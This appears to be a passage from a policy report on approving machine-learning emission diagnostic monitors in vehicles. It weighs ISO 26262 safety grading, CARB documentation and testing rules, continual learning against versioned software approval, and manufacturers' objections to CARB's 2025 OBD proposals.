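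Two CARIAD engineers, Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke, propose filling the gap by adding three phases to the life cycle: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. For each phase, the team decides which properties the result must have, such as robustness or interpretability, and tests for them. Higher ASILs require more effective test methods.

The grading comes from IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO 26262 is based, which ranks methods by rigour. At the lowest rank, a method has few or no objective criteria for passing. For the flow-sensor monitor, engineers might try a few drifts and judge the results by eye. At the middle rank, the criteria are objective. Engineers could require the monitor to detect every 15 percent drift on a grid of engine speeds and loads. The highest rank requires systematic reasons why the property must hold, which would take something like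 the earlier worst-case argument based on physics instead of a large sample.

One argument for this approach is that ISO 26262 has always assigned software an ASIL based on how engineers develop and test it, without requiring a measured failure rate. CARIAD's proposal treats a network the same way. But tests of ordinary code compare the program with a specification, and a learned monitor has only a partial specification. The rank also describes only the method, and CARIAD gives no minimum number of test cases.

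The concept is also meant for driver assistance, such as recognising traffic signs, where labelled images are plentiful. Felix Stahl, a developer at Volkswagen, says it helped his team find "white spots" in its data selection. A diagnostics team could find such gaps just as easily, such as having no examples of leaks below 4 millimetres or of sensors drifting in the cold, but filling them would take far longer.

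Researchers have been more cautious about high ASILs. In their review of ISO 26262, Salay and colleagues favour the lower levels, and Skoglund and colleagues would rather assign the main safety requirement to a conventional safety cage. But by the latter group's reasoning, the complex component keeps part of the requirement where no simple check can cover every failure mode. They don't discuss learned monitors for internal short circuits, but their reasoning implies that such a monitor would keep a safety requirement and its ASIL.

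The standards do not clearly support one side. Since ISO chose not to set a general pass mark in ISO/PAS 8800, the missing ASIL route may also be deliberate, but that is an inference. If the third edition of ISO 26262 covers machine learning, as UL expects, that older standard may provide the answer.

An ASIL for a learned monitor seems defensible if everyone reads it as a grade for the development work, as they do for other software. But a buyer may mistake "ASIL B" for a claim of 90 percent diagnostic coverage, because engineers often use the two together.

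### How much must a manufacturer explain?

California's main OBD regulation requires a written description of every monitoring strategy that covers each step in the monitor's decision-making, with algorithms or diagrams where necessary. A page may be enough to describe a fixed threshold. A manufacturer could also meet the wording for a neural network by listing its structure and coefficients. A reviewer could use the 469 coefficients of Ford's misfire network to recalculate any output by hand, but would still not know which misfires the network misses.

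The rule does not settle whether such a list is enough, so this report infers each side's position from how regulators and manufacturers treat conventional monitors. The argument for demanding a real explanation is that a reviewer can use it to decide where to test. A reviewer who sees that a monitor switches off below a certain temperature, for example, can ask why and try a fault just above that temperature. The choice of tests matters because the official demonstration covers at most three vehicles. The argument for accepting performance evidence is that an explained monitor can still fail. Ford could describe its software for detecting damaged battery cells, but cells still vented in seven cars that had the software.

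CARB already has a test that finds faults a monitor would miss, without relying on an explanation. Diesel vehicles use a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides, and a sensor behind it measures what is left. One monitor checks the sensor, and a second uses the sensor's reading to check the catalyst. Suppose a failed catalyst lets through 100 parts per million, the catalyst monitor reports a fault above 85, and the sensor monitor reports a fault when the sensor reads at least 30 percent low. A sensor that reads 20 percent low will show 80, so neither monitor reports a fault and the vehicle pollutes with no warning. The same happens whenever the sensor reads between 15 and 30 percent low.

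To find this gap, manufacturers fit a catalyst just bad enough to count as failed, degrade the sensor in equal steps and record each monitor's result at each step. In the example, steps of 10 percentage points would expose the gap at 20 percent, while a single step from 0 to 30 percent would miss it.

CARB (2025) accepts several of the manufacturers' complaints about this test in its reasons for the 2025 proposals. Different sensor failures can look the same in some engine conditions, so staff would let a fault report from another sensor monitor count. They would still require the catalyst monitor itself to report a fault at one or more steps, because this helps show where the gap is and how large it is. The Alliance replies that industry never asked for that condition. It also wants the rule to name only two kinds of sensor failure, a wrong scale and an offset, arguing that an open-ended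 list leaves manufacturers unsure what the rule covers and lets the regulator expand the requirement later.

That complaint is fair for a conventional monitor, whose designers know which failures it can detect, but a closed list would remove some of the most informative tests for a learned monitor. Dahiya and Gupta's diesel-sensor monitor gave a familiar diagnosis to more than 90 percent of the groups with unfamiliar faults. Equal steps would also have to be smaller for networks, which may detect drifts of 10 and 20 percent but miss one of 15 percent.

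CARB and the Alliance agree on one form of explanation, which is guidance in the service literature. A failed catalyst can release extra ammonia, which may make a good sensor look faulty. In such cases, CARB would accept a fault report from either part's monitor, provided that the service literature tells technicians to check both parts, and the Alliance does not object. A manufacturer could give similar guidance for a learned monitor that confuses leaks with flow-sensor faults, which might prevent some needless sensor replacements.

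### May a monitor change after approval?

Coursey and colleagues, who won the 2025 engine competition, suggested continual learning after their monitor wrongly flagged 91.3 percent of the healthy data from a new driving cycle. The monitor could adapt during a drive, using data assumed to be healthy, or after the drive, once it has identified the healthy periods. They doubt that any purely data-driven detector can cope with new conditions without adapting.

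The difficulty is deciding which data are healthy. Suppose a flow sensor's reading falls by a further 1 percent of the true flow each month. At a true flow of 40 grams per second, the error grows by 0.4 grams per second each month, so a fixed model with a limit of 5 grams per second reports a fault in the thirteenth month. If a monitor is instead retrained every month on drives it has classified as healthy, each new model has only 0.4 grams per second of new error to detect. The monitor could fail to report a fault even when the sensor reads 30 percent low.

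Engineers could limit the total change that adaptation makes to the model. If adaptation can never shift the predicted airflow by more than 2 grams per second, the monitor reports this fault in the eighteenth month, five months late, instead of missing it entirely. There is a precedent in fuel control, where engine computers adjust the fuel supply as parts age and California requires the OBD system to report a fault when the adjustment reaches its limit. A manufacturer could ask for approval of a learned monitor together with its limits, although a limit is much easier to define for a predicted airflow than for the coefficients of a classifier.

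#### Approval of a fixed version

Approval applies to a particular version of the software. In California, each calibration has an identification number and a verification number, which the vehicle's computer calculates from the stored software and settings. An inspector who reads the expected numbers knows that the vehicle has the approved version. If a monitor rewrote coefficients included in the calculation, the verification number would change and the vehicle might look tampered with. If the manufacturer stored the coefficients outside the calculation, the number would stay the same but no longer identify what the monitor does. Both outcomes are inferences from how the check works.

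Manufacturers can change approved software in vehicles still in production (a running change) or already sold (a field fix), but they have to tell the regulator. Remote updates have made field fixes much easier, and California has begun to adapt its documentation. The documents CARB lists for its 2021 OBD rulemaking include procedures for reporting data records from vehicles reprogrammed over the air.

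CARB's staff report, *Public Hearing to Consider the Proposed Amendments to the On-Road Heavy-Duty Engine* (2025), also proposes dropping the repair label for recalls that change only software. The manufacturer would have to keep a list of the vehicles it had inspected or repaired and, on request, supply the running changes, field fixes and recalls for any vehicle on the list. Staff consider the label less important now because scan tools can easily read the calibration version.

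This reasoning works only if all vehicles with the same version number run the same monitor. With continual learning, each car's monitor would soon differ slightly from the others, and a demonstration on one to three vehicles would not exactly cover any of them. CARB does not discuss this case.

UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates in Europe and other places that apply it, also relies on identifiable versions. The manufacturer must have a certified system for managing updates. Before each release, it must check whether the update affects anything covered by a type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended or obtain a new one, and change the affected software's identification number. For remote updates, it must also show that a failed installation will leave the vehicle safe.

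The regulation defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to its configuration parameters. Retraining a model at the factory and sending its new coefficients to vehicles fits this definition well. A monitor that adjusts itself in the vehicle receives no package and has no new version, so it is unclear how the manufacturer would assess the change before it happened.

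Retraining at the factory therefore looks like the better compromise. The manufacturer can collect data from healthy drives in many vehicles, train a new version, test it and release it to the whole fleet. Sztyber-Betley's experience with retraining suggests that each new version still needs thorough testing. With four releases a year, the manufacturer would also need new faults to test on regularly, or the developers would gradually fit the monitor to the old ones.

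### Missed faults or false warnings?

Manufacturers worry most about warning lamps that come on without good reason. The Alliance writes that drivers will quickly learn to ignore the lamp if it comes on too early or when nothing is wrong. Even after a correct warning, drivers may lose confidence in the system or press politicians to change the inspection programme if the repair is impossible or too expensive. The Alliance's letter contains no survey or repair data to support these claims, but they are plausible, and if drivers ignore the lamp, a monitor's high detection rate doesn't help them.

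False warnings can also be expensive under warranty. For heavy-duty engines from model year 2027, CARB staff propose corrective action when failures in the first five years reach 4 percent of an engine family or 25 vehicles, whichever is greater. For a family of 2,000 engines, the threshold would be 80 failures. If 30 sensors fail and a monitor's false alarms lead workshops to replace another 60, the total of 90 would exceed the threshold unless the manufacturer could show that the 60 were sound. The Alliance does not make this argument, but the risk gives manufacturers another reason to prefer a less sensitive monitor.

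Regulators show their concern with missed faults mainly through rules that require a warning before emissions exceed a set level. But CARB also considers measurement error and false alarms. The proposed hydrocarbon standard for many heavier engines is 60 milligrams per horsepower-hour. Some parts need a monitor only if their failure would raise emissions by 15 percent of the standard, or 9 milligrams. CARB staff would let manufacturers of certain medium-duty engines calculate the 15 percent from the older standard of 140, which gives 21 milligrams. For one function of diesel particulate filters, they would double the percentage to 30, because manufacturers' data showed that results from repeated tests of the same vehicle varied by almost as much as the limit.

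The Alliance also argues that strict detection can increase pollution. As emission limits get lower, measurements vary more relative to the limit, so good and faulty parts become harder to tell apart. Some manufacturers have certified vehicles to a looser emission standard than the vehicles could meet, because they could not satisfy the OBD threshold tied to the stricter one. In its letter, the Alliance does not say how often this happened. If it was common, relaxing the threshold could reduce emissions from healthy vehicles by more than it increased emissions from faulty ones.

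#### Particulate filters

The two sides differ more sharply over how often a monitor should run. In a common design, soot that gets past a diesel filter collects on a sensor until it bridges the gap between two electrodes. The Alliance says this monitor reaches an in-use performance ratio of only about 0.150 in healthy vehicles but a much higher one when the filter is faulty, because the extra soot bridges the gap sooner. It concludes that a new sensor to raise the ratio would cost a lot and do little for air quality. CARB staff have proposed delaying the requirement, by what the Alliance estimates is three years, but have not dropped it.

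The argument is convincing for a badly cracked filter. If ten times as much soot gets through, the gap may close in roughly a tenth of the time. The time shortens much less for a filter that has only just crossed the malfunction threshold, and the letter contains no figures for filters in that condition.

#### Repaired cars that fail inspection

A scan tool cannot erase a permanent fault code. The OBD system erases it only after the monitor has run again and found no fault, so owners cannot hide a fault by clearing the memory just before an inspection. Inspectors also check whether the monitors have completed their tests since someone last cleared the memory. Some monitors run so rarely that a repaired car can take months to pass.

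CARB staff would treat such a monitor as complete after 15 warm-ups and 200 miles, unless it has a stored permanent code. The Alliance wants to remove this exception. In its example, a heater monitor detects a fault in winter, the owner has it repaired in spring, and the monitor does not run again until the weather turns cold. CARB answers that a stored permanent code may mean the fault is still there.

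Each side is right about some cars, but nobody has published how many cars fit each side's case. The manufacturers have one strong point, which is that under the proposal, inspectors could ignore a car's permanent code and still find its monitor incomplete because of that code. CARB took the 15 warm-ups and 200 miles from California's Bureau of Automotive Repair, which uses them to decide when to ignore a permanent code. A learned monitor that abstained in unfamiliar conditions would run less often and could cause more of these cases.

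### Who should bear the cost of the data?

The Alliance supports most of the 2025 OBD proposals, which generally relax or delay requirements. It says OBD already uses about half of a vehicle's powertrain computing power, and it objects to several demands for data and testing. The last column gives CARB staff's position as reported in the letter.

| Requirement | Manufacturers' objection | CARB staff's position |
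|---|---|---|
| Store two snapshots for each of five fault codes in every critical control unit | Hundreds of data items that would not help technicians; five codes per vehicle should be enough | None reported; the group believes staff did not intend this |
| Collect data on how parts age in use, to check accelerated ageing | Much of the data has little to do with ageing | The data will not decide approval, but manufacturers must collect them |
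| Test communication with every critical control unit soon after production starts | Some units are behind airbags or seats, and results are due within three months | The later tests are more limited, and manufacturers should design vehicles for access |
| Test high-mileage engines from customers' vehicles | About $1 million per programme, and suitable vehicles are hard to find | Lower mileage requirements and four years instead of three |

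Simple arithmetic supports the mileage objection. The largest diesel engines would need at least 390,000 miles, or about 267 miles every day for four years. A local delivery truck that covers 65 miles a day would reach about 95,000 in that time. Even the smallest diesel class in the proposal would need 135,000 miles, or about 92 a day. Manufacturers would therefore have to test mainly long-haul or otherwise heavily used vehicles, whose engines may age differently from those in city traffic.

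The group is less persuasive when it calls spending $1 million "to confirm expected product performance" unnecessary, pointing out that California already inspects heavy vehicles every quarter. For vehicles with modern OBD, those inspections rely on the OBD system's own results, so they cannot find a fault that the monitors have missed, but an independent test at high mileage could. Manufacturers have especially little reason to assume that a learned monitor trained on fairly new engines will still perform as expected after 390,000 miles.

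The snapshots might also provide labelled examples if workshops paired each one with a confirmed diagnosis. Storing ten times as many would not help unless somebody inspected the parts, and snapshots exist only for faults that a monitor has detected. A smaller number with reliable repair findings would probably be more useful to developers. Neither the Alliance nor CARB discusses this use.

CARB did make some concessions on paperwork. Its staff report proposes standard templates for OBD information and test data, to make applications easier to review. The Alliance thanks staff for withdrawing two templates for reporting in-use monitor performance after production begins, which it considered resource-intensive. Suppliers had fewer reservations about the wider package of heavy-duty emission rules that contains the OBD changes. MECA (2025), an association whose members make emission controls,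 sensors and OBD systems, sent supportive comments. Its members would sell some of the equipment that tighter monitoring requires.

#### What happened to the proposals

CARB has not yet formally answered the letter. The staff's published reasons date from September 2025, so they respond to earlier discussions with manufacturers. The board was due to consider the proposals on November 20, 2025, but CARB postponed the hearing on November 7, according to its *Notice of Rescheduled Public Hearing* (2026). The Alliance sent its letter three days after the postponement. CARB's index of OBD rulemakings still shows the original hearing date.

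*CARB delays Omnibus public hearing* (2025), in the trucking magazine CCJ, reports that the delay came a week after a federal judge barred California from enforcing the Clean Truck Partnership, a 2023 agreement with engine makers that had led to the proposals. The article does not say that the injunction caused the delay.

When the board met on March 26, 2026, it considered only the emergency rules that keep older emission requirements in force while the courts consider the federal waivers. Those rules include the OBD sections but not the relief manufacturers had requested. The Alliance had told CARB that manufacturers needed the OBD changes to comply beyond the 2026 model year. According to CARB's *Notice of Public Availability of Modified Text and Availability of Additional Documents* (2026), issued that April, the board may consider the other amendments at a later hearing, and CARB will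 reply to comments in a final statement of reasons. CARB was still correcting errors in the emergency rules in August, according to CCJ's *CARB updating emergency emission regulations* (2026).
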